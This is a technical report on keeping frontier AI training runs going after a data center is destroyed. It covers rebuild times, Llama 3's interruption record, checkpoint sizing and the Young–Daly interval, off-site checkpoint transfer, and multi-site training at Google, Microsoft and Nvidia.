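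A government could replace a destroyed site with one owned by another company. If all five gigawatt sites that Epoch AI expected in 2026 are operating and one is destroyed, any of the other four could replace its full capacity. The government would need the legal power to take over a site and would probably have to compensate its owner. The takeover would halt whatever the owner was training, and the two companies would have to trust each other with valuable secrets. Switching to a different manufacturer's chips would cause a delay, since engineers would have to adapt and retest software written for Nvidia's GPUs before it could run well on Google's TPUs.

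The spare chips will often be in several places. Epoch AI's list has only one gigawatt site per company, so a company that loses its largest campus may have to combine several smaller ones. It can do that quickly only if its software already supports training across distant sites. Preparing for multi-site training is therefore somewhat useful even to a company that normally trains on one campus.

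### How long rebuilding would take

These estimates are for restoring the full gigawatt at the original site. They assume that no further attack occurs, that the operator has enough money and places its orders immediately, and that the site keeps its grid connection and does not need new gas turbines.

| Damage | Months to rebuild | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and switchgear destroyed; chips, main structure and large transformers intact | 3 to 13 | Three months of repairs if spares are available; otherwise 10 months for switchgear plus three to install it |
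| Buildings and chips destroyed; substation intact | 12 to 24 | The projected time for Colossus 2 at the low end; twice that for a slower operator that still has land, permits and power |
| Everything destroyed, including the large transformers | 15 to 51 | One year for new transformers, as in Ukraine, or four years at the slow end of the American market, plus three months to install them |

With suitable spare transformers in storage, rebuilding a totally destroyed site would take an estimated 12 to 24 months instead of 15 to 51, because construction would again be the slowest step. Without spares, a leading AI company would still probably finish in the lower half of the longer range, since it could pay for priority or ask its government for help. Part of the site could reopen much earlier. If the substation had survived, rebuilding as fast as Colossus 2 was built would restore the first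 200 megawatts in about six months.

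## Llama 3's interruptions: how checkpoints limit the work lost

Moving a training run to other chips avoids the long wait for rebuilding, but only if a recent checkpoint survives. Developers already rely on checkpoints because large runs often fail even without an attack. Meta published an unusually detailed record of such failures for Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters.

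### 466 interruptions in 54 days

Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times, or between eight and nine times a day. Meta planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected:

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU memory | 72 |
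| Software bugs | 54 |
| Other GPU problems | 48 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
| Everything else | 30 |

GPU problems therefore caused 268 interruptions, or 64 percent. (Meta gives 58.7 percent, but its table lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of the total when they are 35 percent.)

Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the 54 days on useful training. It lost at most 130 hours, an average of less than 17 minutes per interruption, including repeated work and restarts. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

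All of these failures were small. A broken GPU stopped the other 16,383, but those GPUs and the storage system holding the checkpoints were still there when the run resumed. The record shows that a run can be stopped hundreds of times with little harm if the chips and the checkpoints survive.

### Failures since Llama 3

Larger runs fail more often because they have more parts. The table gives the average time between unexpected interruptions. The figure for 32,000 GPUs assumes eight GPUs per server, as in the Llama 3 cluster.

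| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours |
| A later recurring job at Meta | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours |
| Meta's estimate for its largest runs | 100,000 | 18 minutes |
| A projection quoted in *Leto* | 131,072 | 14 minutes |

Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in the later job, against about 3.8 for Llama 3. Meta had fixed some of the faults in its GPUs and learned to remove bad GPUs quickly, so memory became the most common cause of interruptions. At the later job's rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes. Meta estimates 18 minutes, possibly because the largest clusters are less reliable per server or because the two figures come from different hardware. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the 14-minute projection, which implies about the same failure rate per GPU as Meta's 18 minutes.

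ByteDance has also kept its losses small. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful training. ByteDance keeps enough spare servers ready to cover the number of simultaneous failures expected on all but the worst 1 percent of days. It calculates that number by assuming that servers fail independently.

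A few faulty servers can cause a large share of failures. On a 504-GPU cluster in South Korea, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server had to be left out of training (*From Detection to Recovery* (2026)). Removing such servers and keeping some spares works well against ordinary failures, but a strike disables reliable and faulty servers alike, along with any spares in the same building.

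### What a checkpoint contains

Nearly all of a checkpoint consists of the parameters and the optimizer state. In a common arrangement, each parameter takes up 14 bytes:

| Part | Number format | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters as used in the forward and backward passes | 16-bit | 2 |
| Full-precision parameters | 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | 32-bit each | 8 |

A model with one trillion parameters then has a checkpoint of 10¹² × 14 bytes, or 14 terabytes. The 16-bit parameters are rounded versions of the 32-bit ones, so an operator could leave them out and store 12 terabytes. Checkpoints don't need gradients, because the next training step computes new ones. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, uses a similar size of 15 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model.

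The rest of the checkpoint is small but important. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (Mazzie, 2026) lists descriptive metadata and the state of the random-number generator. Salpekar and colleagues save the run's position in the training data at every step, but write the model to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step.

A checkpoint's size does not depend on how many chips train the model, because the operator needs to save only one of the model's identical copies.

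### How often to save

Frequent saves limit the work a failure destroys, but if the chips have to wait during each save, the waiting adds up to a lot of lost time. The Young–Daly rule gives the interval between saves that loses the least time overall. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains that John Young published the rule in 1974 and that Daly later refined it to include recovery time.

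Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let M be the mean time between failures, C the time that training pauses for each save, T the interval between saves and R the time needed to restart. Between one failure and the next, the run makes M/T saves, each of which costs C. The failure strikes on average halfway between two saves, so the run repeats T/2 of work. The time lost per failure is

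L = (M/T) × C + T/2 + R

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to T to zero:

−MC/T² + 1/2 = 0, so T = √(2CM)

The formula does not include R because a restart takes equally long however often the run saves. At the best interval, the run loses as much time to saving as to repeating work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) uses this property to explain the formula, which is approximate and works well when C is much shorter than M.

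For Llama 3, M was 54 days divided by 419, or about 186 minutes. If each save paused training for 30 seconds, the best interval would have been

T = √(2 × 0.5 × 186) ≈ 13.6 minutes

In every 186 minutes, the run would then spend about 6.8 minutes saving checkpoints and 6.8 repeating lost work, or 7.3 percent of its time, not counting restarts.

Good storage can save a checkpoint in less than 30 seconds. The supercomputer Aurora can save a model of Llama 3's size in under 10 seconds, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. Techzine reports about 18 seconds for a commercial system in tests with models of up to 1.25 trillion parameters. The best interval between checkpoints is proportional to the square root of the pause, so a tenfold shorter pause of 3 seconds would have cut Llama 3's best interval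 only about threefold, to 4.3 minutes.

At 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes. With the same 30-second pause for each save, the best interval between saves is 4.2 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take up almost a quarter of the run. MLCommons recommends about 20 saves between failures and calculates that a cluster of this size should save every 1.5 minutes. Each pause could last only 4.4 seconds if the share of time spent saving is to stay below 5 percent.

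### Saving without stopping

Developers avoid most of this lost time with asynchronous checkpointing, in which training continues while the system writes the checkpoint to storage. In ByteDance's *MegaScale* system, each GPU took several seconds to copy its part of the model to its server's main memory, then resumed training while a background process sent the data to shared storage (*MegaScale* (2024)). DeepSeek used a similar method to save every five minutes, so it lost at most the last five minutes of progress in a hardware failure (*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024)).

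In the Young–Daly formula, C then covers only the few seconds of copying within the server. But if that server is lost before the background transfer finishes, the checkpoint can be lost with it.

In-memory checkpointing uses the main memory of other servers as the backup. *Gemini* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a system, which is unrelated to Google's Gemini models. A typical server in their tests had 320 gigabytes of memory on its GPUs and 1,152 gigabytes of main memory, enough for a few checkpoints. The network between servers is also much faster than the connection to remote storage, so the system could save at every training step without slowing the run. By comparison, the developers of BLOOM, an earlier language model, saved to remote storage only every three hours.

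This method has since become much more common. Wan and colleagues save a checkpoint at every step in ByteDance's production clusters, which slows training by less than 0.9 percent. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that copies the optimizer state to neighboring servers at every step and resumes training about 40 seconds after a failure.

The 2,048 servers of the Llama 3 cluster could be paired, with each server storing its partner's part of the checkpoint as well as its own. The data would then survive the failure of a GPU or even a whole server. If two servers failed at the same moment, data would be lost only if they were partners, and the chance of that is 1 in 2,047. But a strike that destroyed the building would destroy both servers in every pair.

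A strike could erase a checkpoint kept only in memory without hitting the servers, because main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. In the UAE, firefighters cut all power to the burning data center, which would have erased such a checkpoint from every server in the building, including the undamaged ones.

### Several layers of storage

Large operators combine these methods in tiers. Messer and Kakurin (2025) describe Google's version in *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing*. The software first saves checkpoints to each server's memory. It then copies them to a nearby server, where the connection is fastest, and to one in a different group of chips, which is less likely to fail at the same time. Finally, it sends some of the checkpoints to cloud storage. Before this system, Google's customers could save a checkpoint only every 30 minutes and sometimes waited 30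 minutes to load one.

Amazon offers a similar service, AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing*. Both companies fall back on permanent storage only when no copy in the cluster has survived. After a strike, permanent storage would be the only tier left, and it would survive only if it was outside the region, unlike the copies that Amazon's customers lost in Bahrain.

Developers update this last tier much less often than the others. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) analyzed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs that used storage from VAST Data, Lockwood's employer. One run, for a model with about 800 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes, and each took 3.6 minutes to write. Lockwood infers that developers keep more frequent copies on the servers' own drives, which survive most failures. Only about 5 percent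 of Llama 3's failures disabled a whole server.

That schedule makes sense for ordinary failures, but the headline recovery times are a poor guide to recovery from a strike. In the newest research, Kim and colleagues let a failed program restart on the same GPUs with the model still in GPU memory, and it recovers 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best systems that load a checkpoint. If the hardware is lost, their system must load an ordinary checkpoint.

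### Sending a checkpoint to another location

A 14-terabyte checkpoint is 112 trillion bits. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, it takes

112,000 / 100 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

At 2 gigabits per second, it takes 56,000 seconds, or about 16 hours. Both figures assume that the connection runs at full speed and carries nothing else.

A strike can erase nearly twice as many minutes of work as a checkpoint takes to send, even if the operator sends copies back to back. Suppose a copy leaves at noon over the faster connection and arrives at 12:19. It contains the state of the run at noon, so it is already 19 minutes old. The next copy leaves at 12:19 and would arrive at 12:38. If a strike destroys the site at 12:37, the second copy is incomplete, so the operator has to resume from the noon copy and loses 37 minutes of work.

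If a run saves a checkpoint every S minutes and each copy takes D minutes to send, the run can start sending a new copy at most once every P minutes, where P is the larger of S and D. A strike then destroys between D and D + P minutes of work, and D + P/2 on average. Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning for ordinary failures.

The table assumes that saving is faster than sending, so P = D:

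| Connection | Time to send 14 terabytes | Average work lost | Most work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 19 minutes | 28 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 3.1 hours | 4.7 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 2 gigabits per second | 16 hours | 23 hours | 31 hours |

A faster connection helps less when a run saves checkpoints less often. A run that saves every 40 minutes and takes 19 minutes to send each checkpoint can lose up to 59 minutes of work. Doubling the connection speed would reduce this only to about 49 minutes.

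All of these losses are small compared with the months it takes to rebuild a site. Even the slowest connection in the table limits the loss to 31 hours of training, about 1.4 percent of a 90-day run. The fastest connection is modest by the standards of a training cluster, since each GPU in the Llama 3 network had a 400-gigabit connection. Copying happens in the background and takes almost no time from training, so the Young–Daly rule gives no reason to copy rarely, and an operator can send checkpoints as often as the connection allows.

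The copy should be near the chips that would use it. If it is in an archive with only a 2-gigabit-per-second connection, moving it to a new cluster takes another 16 hours.

A run that already spans several sites may not need a separate transfer for this purpose. In Meta's test with twelve copies of the model, a copy that had dropped out fetched the current parameters and optimizer state from one of the others. If each site held at least one complete copy of both, the surviving sites would have a state no more than about one step old. However, some systems divide the optimizer state among all the chips to save memory, so a single site may not hold all of it. When sites train separately for many steps, their parameters also differ between synchronizations, which makes it harder to save a consistent checkpoint. A permanent copy elsewhere is still useful in case an attack stops every site at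 once.

### Restoring at a different site

A checkpoint that reaches another site safely may still fail to load there. Llama 3's software restarted the run hundreds of times, but always in Meta's cluster. After a strike, the operator would have to restart on different machines, probably with a different number of chips.

Each chip saves only its own part of the model, so a checkpoint consists of thousands of pieces that match the original layout. Software has to divide the data again, or reshard it, to use a different layout. Wan and colleagues list incorrect resharding settings among the causes of jobs that hang at ByteDance. Small tests may also miss problems. Engineers on the South Korean cluster had tested with two to four servers, but a storage bottleneck appeared only when training used about 60.

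Engineers also need to check whether a restored run is correct. Kim and colleagues list what an exact continuation requires: the same data in the same order, the same random numbers, the same configuration, and calculations that always give the same result. ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps after changing their code and check that the new run reproduces the old one exactly. On a different type of chip, small rounding differences would probably make an exact match impossible. The run could still produce an equally good model, but engineers would find it harder to tell harmless differences from a faulty restore.

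### Corrupted and altered checkpoints

Sometimes a chip calculates a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It caused only six of Llama 3's interruptions, but Meta's later job had 37 interruptions from this and similar numerical problems. Salpekar and colleagues traced them to seven servers, and some investigations took several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

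Replication does not protect against this kind of damage. Wan and colleagues point out that averaging the gradients lets a single corrupted one affect the parameters on every server. The next checkpoint then contains the error, as does every copy of that checkpoint, wherever it is stored.

Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, because engineers may discover an error only after the run has saved another. Google's software deletes older checkpoints in the cluster once a new one is complete, so an operator using it would have to store them elsewhere. Keeping one checkpoint a day for a 90-day run would take 1.26 petabytes, about half a percent of the storage that Meta had for Llama 3. If engineers then discovered an error after three days, they would lose three or four days of work instead of the whole run.

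An attacker could cause the same damage on purpose, possibly as part of the covert sabotage envisaged under MAIM. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can reveal changes made to a checkpoint after it was saved, provided that the attacker cannot change the checksum too, but not errors already in the parameters when they were saved. The off-site storage should also reject any command from the training cluster to delete or overwrite old checkpoints, or an intruder who controlled the cluster could destroy the backups before a strike.

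Every extra copy also gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Encryption reduces this risk, but the operator has to keep the key somewhere a strike cannot reach.

### Missing data and code

A checkpoint records the run's position in the training data but does not include the data. At 4 bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 59 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can transfer in about 79 minutes. Images and video would take far more space. The operator can copy most of the data before training begins but has to keep the copy up to date. Meta, for example, changed the data mix several times while training Llama 3.

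The code changes even more often. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 deliberate restarts across ByteDance's training jobs over three months, most of them to improve the code or try new settings. ByteDance records each change in a database so that engineers can reproduce it. If the only copy of that database is at the destroyed site, the surviving checkpoint may not work with the older code available elsewhere.

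A rehearsal at the backup site can reveal most of these problems before an attack. Engineers would load a recent checkpoint using only the code, data and keys stored at that site, train for a few dozen steps, and compare the results with the original run. One copy of the model in Meta's test used 8,192 GPUs. At the assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, using that many for an hour would cost about $33,000.

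## Google's Gemini models: one run across several data centers

Google has trained Gemini models in several data centers at once since the first version in 2023. If a strike destroyed one of them, the others would already have suitable chips, working software and probably a current copy of the model. Meta trained Llama 3 405B in one cluster, so after a strike there it would have had to restart the run elsewhere. Google has described how its Gemini runs recovered from broken hardware, and the same methods might help a run survive the loss of a site.

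### Pods, cubes and slices

Google's training runs for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 2.5 each spanned more than one data center. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself, and groups them into pods. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of the first generation, used pods of 4,096 chips, according to *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023). Chips in the same pod have fast direct connections, so they can share the work on one copy of the model. Google used data parallelism across the pods, averaging their gradients at every step over its data center network. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 used the same approach with pods of 8,960 chips.

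Each rack in a pod holds a cube of 64 chips, four along each side (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). Optical switches connect the cubes by steering light with tiny mirrors. Software can therefore combine any working cubes in the pod into a larger block, called a slice. Before Google introduced these switches, a 128-chip slice needed 128 adjacent idle chips.

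The switches also make it easy to keep spares. A pod of Ironwood, a TPU from 2025, has 144 cubes. Four slices of 2,048 chips use 128 of them, which leaves 16 to replace any that fail.

### Gemini 1.0: recovering from a copy in memory

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told Data Center Dynamics in December 2023 that Google had trained Gemini Ultra at multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each. He would not say how many. One reason was that a single site had too little space and power. The other was resilience in case a site was lost, at least temporarily, to a problem such as a power failure.

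In earlier runs, Google had periodically saved checkpoints to storage and reloaded one after a failure. For Gemini 1.0, it kept redundant copies of the model's state in the memory of the machines doing the training. Google describes the recovery only briefly, but the sequence was probably this:

1. A chip or server fails, and the run stops because one gradient is missing.
2. The optical switches replace the broken cube with a spare, which takes about 10 seconds.
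3. The new chips copy the model's state from an intact replica.
4. All the pods resume training together.

Google credits this method with raising the goodput of its largest training job from 85 to 97 percent. Over a 90-day run, that would reduce lost time from 13.5 days to 2.7.

The method might also preserve the model in a strike. Each pod held at least one complete set of parameters, so if one data center had been destroyed, another set should have survived elsewhere. The optimizer state is less certain to have survived, because Google has not explained how it was divided among the pods. Google also has not said whether the redundant copies were in different buildings.

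### Gemini 2.5: continuing with fewer slices

Copying the state from memory shortens a stop, but the whole run still has to wait for replacement chips, which could take 10 minutes or more on Google's system. For Gemini 2.5, Google changed the software so that the run could continue without the failed slice.

When a slice fails, the system removes it and reorganizes the run around the remaining slices, which takes tens of seconds. Training then continues at about 97 percent of normal speed until the failed slice recovers and can rejoin.

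Google offers its customers a similar choice. Google's *What happens when one machine dies* describes one option that waits for a replacement slice and another that immediately reloads the last usable checkpoint on the surviving slices, then runs more slowly until the replacement arrives. Google Cloud's *Resilient training with Pathways* warns that customers may have to divide the data again or recompile the model for the new number of slices. The internal Gemini system may work differently, but it has to handle the same problems.

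Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Three interruptions an hour would have stopped the run half the time if each lasted 10 minutes, but only 3.3 percent of the time if each lasted 40 seconds.

That matches Google's figures. The chips were computing for 93.4 percent of the run. About half of the remaining 6.6 percent went to elastic reorganizations after failures that the system handled properly, and the other half went to rare cases in which elasticity failed. Google does not describe these cases. Losing a site would be a far larger failure than a typical hardware fault, so it could easily become another such case.

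Jouppi and colleagues give the goodput as 93 percent and compare it with 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. The gap is wider if goodput includes only useful new steps, as in Google's 2023 definition. About 4.5 percent of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeated or rolled back while engineers debugged the model, which leaves

0.934 × 0.955 ≈ 89 percent

For judging resilience to hardware failures, 93 percent is the better figure, since debugging would have taken time on perfect hardware too.

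Google also became much faster at finding chips that produce wrong results without reporting an error. Finding the faulty machine could take many hours on earlier large runs, and engineers then had to repeat many steps. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the system immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed a real hardware error, or roughly one error in every 6,700 steps. In a multi-site run, this check helps keep an error at one site from reaching the others.

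### Larger runs since Gemini 2.5

Google has published less about how it trained Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) names the type of chip and the software, including Pathways, the system that coordinated the earlier runs. It doesn't give the number of sites, the number of chips or the goodput.

Google's newer network equipment is clearly meant for larger multi-site runs. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, write that training now needs more power and space than one data center can provide. Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites. A million chips would fill at least eight such data centers, so losing one of eight equal ones would leave 87.5 percent of the capacity. These figures are capacities, and Google has not said that any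 Gemini run was this large. The goodput of over 97 percent in Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* is also a design target.

Elasticity becomes less effective as a run grows, because every reorganization briefly stops all the slices. A Google team simulated this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), assuming that each chip fails once a year on average:

| Chips in the run | Average time between failures | Goodput without elasticity | Goodput with elasticity |
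|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% |

At 2.4 million chips, another failure often occurs before the run has finished adjusting to the previous one. Google has since tested an asynchronous system that keeps the chips from all stopping together after a failure, although *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) still describes tight synchronization as highly effective for today's leading models.

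### How far apart the sites are

Google has not published the distances between the data centers it used for Gemini, but in February 2025 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Gemini 1.5 had trained on chips in several metropolitan areas. The connections between them had high bandwidth and fairly long latency. Dean said that Google's largest runs were fully synchronous across metropolitan areas.

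Dean added that a 50-millisecond delay hardly matters when each step takes several seconds. The figure was an illustration and is little evidence of how far apart Google's data centers are. A signal would need about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, not counting equipment delays, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024).

These three industry analysts give the most specific estimate of the distances. They infer that Google was linking a group of campuses about 15 miles (24 kilometers) apart, with another about 50 miles (80 kilometers) away. They also believe Google's software could run synchronous training across several campuses within one region, which they define as an area less than 100 kilometers across. They do not establish which of these campuses trained which Gemini model.

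The clues are compatible. Two cities 80 kilometers apart can count as separate metropolitan areas, so Dean's description does not imply that the sites were hundreds of kilometers apart. Jouppi and colleagues write that Google can train across "multiple regions" with a goodput above 90 percent, which suggests longer distances. But they do not define "region", and the Gemini 2.5 report they cite mentions only multiple data centers.

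Google could probably spread a run more widely. Patel and colleagues expect latency to become the main obstacle over long distances, while Dean and his colleague Noam Shazeer, who joined the interview, think only bandwidth matters. Dean and Shazeer have the better argument when sites exchange only gradients.

The distance between sites determines which events could disable several of them at once. Buildings less than a kilometer apart may share a substation and effectively be one site, so splitting a run between them protects it mainly against a fire or fault in one building.

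An attacker would normally need separate strikes to hit campuses 24 to 80 kilometers apart. But these campuses are about as close together as Amazon's availability zones, and Iran damaged several zones in the same region. The campuses may also depend on the same regional power grid, so a large blackout could stop all of them without damaging any chips.

Sites hundreds of kilometers apart are much less likely to lose power together. An attacker using short-range drones or a local sabotage team would have to mount a separate operation against each one. Distance helps less against a state with long-range missiles, and most of the protection then comes from the number of sites the state would have to hit.

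### From a lost slice to a lost site

The Gemini runs show that a frontier model can be trained across several data centers with little loss of time, and that training can continue through several hardware failures an hour. However, Google's published accounts describe no run that permanently lost a whole site.

A site is much larger than a slice. If speed falls in proportion to the missing chips, a drop to 97 percent means that a slice held about 3 percent of the chips in the Gemini 2.5 run. In a hypothetical run with 32 equal slices divided evenly among four sites, losing one slice would leave 97 percent of the capacity, while losing one site would leave 75 percent. With only two sites, losing one would leave 50 percent.

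The missing slices would also not return within minutes. When a slice drops out, the run normally processes a smaller batch of data at each step. A batch 3 percent smaller for a short time should make little difference, but engineers might not want to train for weeks with one 25 percent smaller. They could restore the original size by giving each surviving slice a third more data, but each step would then take about a third longer.

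The software could be a more immediate problem, because a single program coordinated all the chips in both the Gemini 1.0 and 2.5 runs. This made failures easier to diagnose, but a strike on the site where the program ran would stop the other sites too. In its descriptions of the two runs, Google does not say where the program ran or whether another site had a standby.

The surviving sites would also need a connection that does not pass through the destroyed one. If three sites are connected in a line, losing the middle one leaves two working sites that cannot exchange gradients.

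If the coordinator, the connections and a complete copy of the model all survived, elasticity might restart the run within minutes. If elasticity failed, engineers would have to restart from a checkpoint at the remaining sites, which might take hours or a few days, compared with the one to four weeks it might take to move a run to unprepared machines.

Google could test this without damaging anything by disconnecting one site during a run. With four equal sites, disconnecting one for an hour would lose the equivalent of 15 minutes of the full run's computing, plus the time needed to fix whatever went wrong. Google does not mention such a test in its accounts of the Gemini runs.

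## Microsoft's Fairwater sites: training over links of about 1,000 kilometers

Microsoft is connecting its Fairwater sites, a family of data centers built to train and run AI models. They are much farther apart than the campuses analysts associate with Gemini. The first two, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the sites are far apart because land and electricity were easier to find in separate places. Protection was not the stated reason. Shorter links are already a commercial product. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes one that makes two data centers 83 kilometers apart appear as a single cluster.

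### The sites and the network in late 2026

The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, each Fairwater site can join hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs in one network, with 72 GPUs per rack and connections of 800 gigabits per second between GPUs.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimate the size of the two sites. They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same amount.

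| | Near Atlanta | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Started operating | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Computing in July 2026 | 769,000 H100-equivalents | 446,000 H100-equivalents |
| Power for computing equipment | 636 megawatts | 369 megawatts |
| Projected for 2028 | No further growth | 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 2,263 megawatts |

Microsoft announced in June 2026 that the Wisconsin site was fully operational, as w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports. By Epoch AI's count, however, only the first of eleven planned buildings was running, and the second should follow in February 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* still listed Wisconsin as having the largest planned capacity of any site it tracked.

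A dedicated network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN (wide area network), connects the two sites to each other and to older AI supercomputers. It has 120,000 miles of optical fiber, some newly built and some that Microsoft acquired years earlier. The industry usually counts each strand in a cable separately, so the routes are probably much shorter.

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits per second. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie write in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (2025) that it supports more than 300 terabits per second and that Microsoft planned for growth beyond 10,000. For comparison, Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security reliability and high availability* gives the company's whole long-distance network a capacity of more than 4,000 terabits per second.

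### How long an exchange takes

Light needs about 6 milliseconds to travel 1,100 kilometers through fiber. Real routes are less direct, so 10 milliseconds is more realistic.

Sending the gradients takes longer. A model with one trillion parameters has one trillion gradient values, which at 16 bits each come to 16 terabits. If each site first adds up its own gradients, it has to send only that total to the other site. At 400 terabits per second, this takes

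16 / 400 = 0.04 seconds

A training run would get only part of that capacity. Guthrie's figure is a maximum for a network that serves several sites and many kinds of work, and Microsoft has not published the capacity between Wisconsin and Atlanta. A tenth is a reasonable guess. A run would get that much if, for example, the route between the two sites had a quarter of the total capacity and the run could use 40 percent of that quarter.

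| Share of the 400 terabits | Capacity for the run | Time to send 16 terabits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 400 terabits per second | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 percent | 40 terabits per second | 0.4 seconds |
| 1 percent | 4 terabits per second | 4 seconds |

These times are all short compared with the 20-second steps in Meta's test. Since much of the exchange can overlap with computation, using only 1 percent of the capacity might not slow the run much. Storing gradients at 32 bits would double the times.

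Microsoft says the network should support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Sending the gradients of a 100-trillion-parameter model would take 40 seconds at a tenth of the network's capacity. But each training step would involve far more computation, so the exchange could still finish within the step.

The AI WAN is far too slow to replace the network inside a site. If 100,000 GPUs each have an 800-gigabit-per-second connection, their combined capacity is 80,000 terabits per second, 200 times that of the AI WAN. Each copy of the model should therefore stay at one site, as in the Meta and Google runs.

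### Nvidia's test over 1,000 kilometers

Nvidia tested this arrangement in 2025 with Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters. Nvidia first trained it on 3,072 GPUs in one data center, then on the same number split evenly between two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back, about twice the theoretical minimum.

The two-site run ran at more than 96 percent of the single-site speed. At 96 percent, training that takes 90 days at one site would take almost 94 days at two.

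Nvidia kept the loss small by averaging the gradients in three stages:

1. Within each data center, the GPUs add up their gradients, and each GPU keeps the total for one portion.
2. GPUs holding the same portion at the two sites combine their totals over the long link.
3. Within each data center, the GPUs share the finished portions.

The software also divided the second stage into small pieces, so that the GPUs could keep computing during the exchange.

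How Nvidia's software stores the optimizer state matters more for surviving a strike than the speed does. The software divides the state among the GPUs within each data center and keeps a complete copy at both sites. If one site were destroyed, the other would have everything it needed to continue training.

Nvidia also considers pipeline parallelism suitable for long links. Each group of chips holds different layers of the model and passes its results to the next group. If engineers put the first half of the layers at one site and the second half at the other, the run might be just as fast, but a strike on either site would destroy half of every copy of the model. The surviving site could not continue without a checkpoint from elsewhere.

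The test used about 2 percent as many GPUs as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate for a single Fairwater building. With more GPUs working on the same batch, each step is shorter and leaves less time to run the exchange during computation. Nvidia does not mention disconnecting a site in its account, so the 96 percent figure applies only while both sites and the link are working.

### Which jobs have used several sites

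Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, described Fairwater in November 2025 as "a network of sites supporting that one job." According to Epoch AI, the Wisconsin site did not start operating until April 2026, so Speirs could not have been describing a completed run across both sites. Microsoft's descriptions of the network do not name any model trained across both sites. Both are now operating, so such a run is possible, and the figures above suggest it would be efficient.

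OpenAI, which probably uses both sites, had already needed more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a company discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5* that no single cluster had enough computing available, so "we had to go to multicluster training." Kryś and colleagues count GPT-4.5 as a multi-site run, though Tootoonchian spoke only of clusters, not data centers. He said that OpenAI could barely keep up with running the system and that another tenfold increase in scale would mainly require fault tolerance.

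Several sites can also support one job without exchanging gradients. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, needs this exchange at every step. In reinforcement learning, however, the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, so one site can generate the attempts while another updates the model. A site can also generate synthetic training data, which requires sending little except text.

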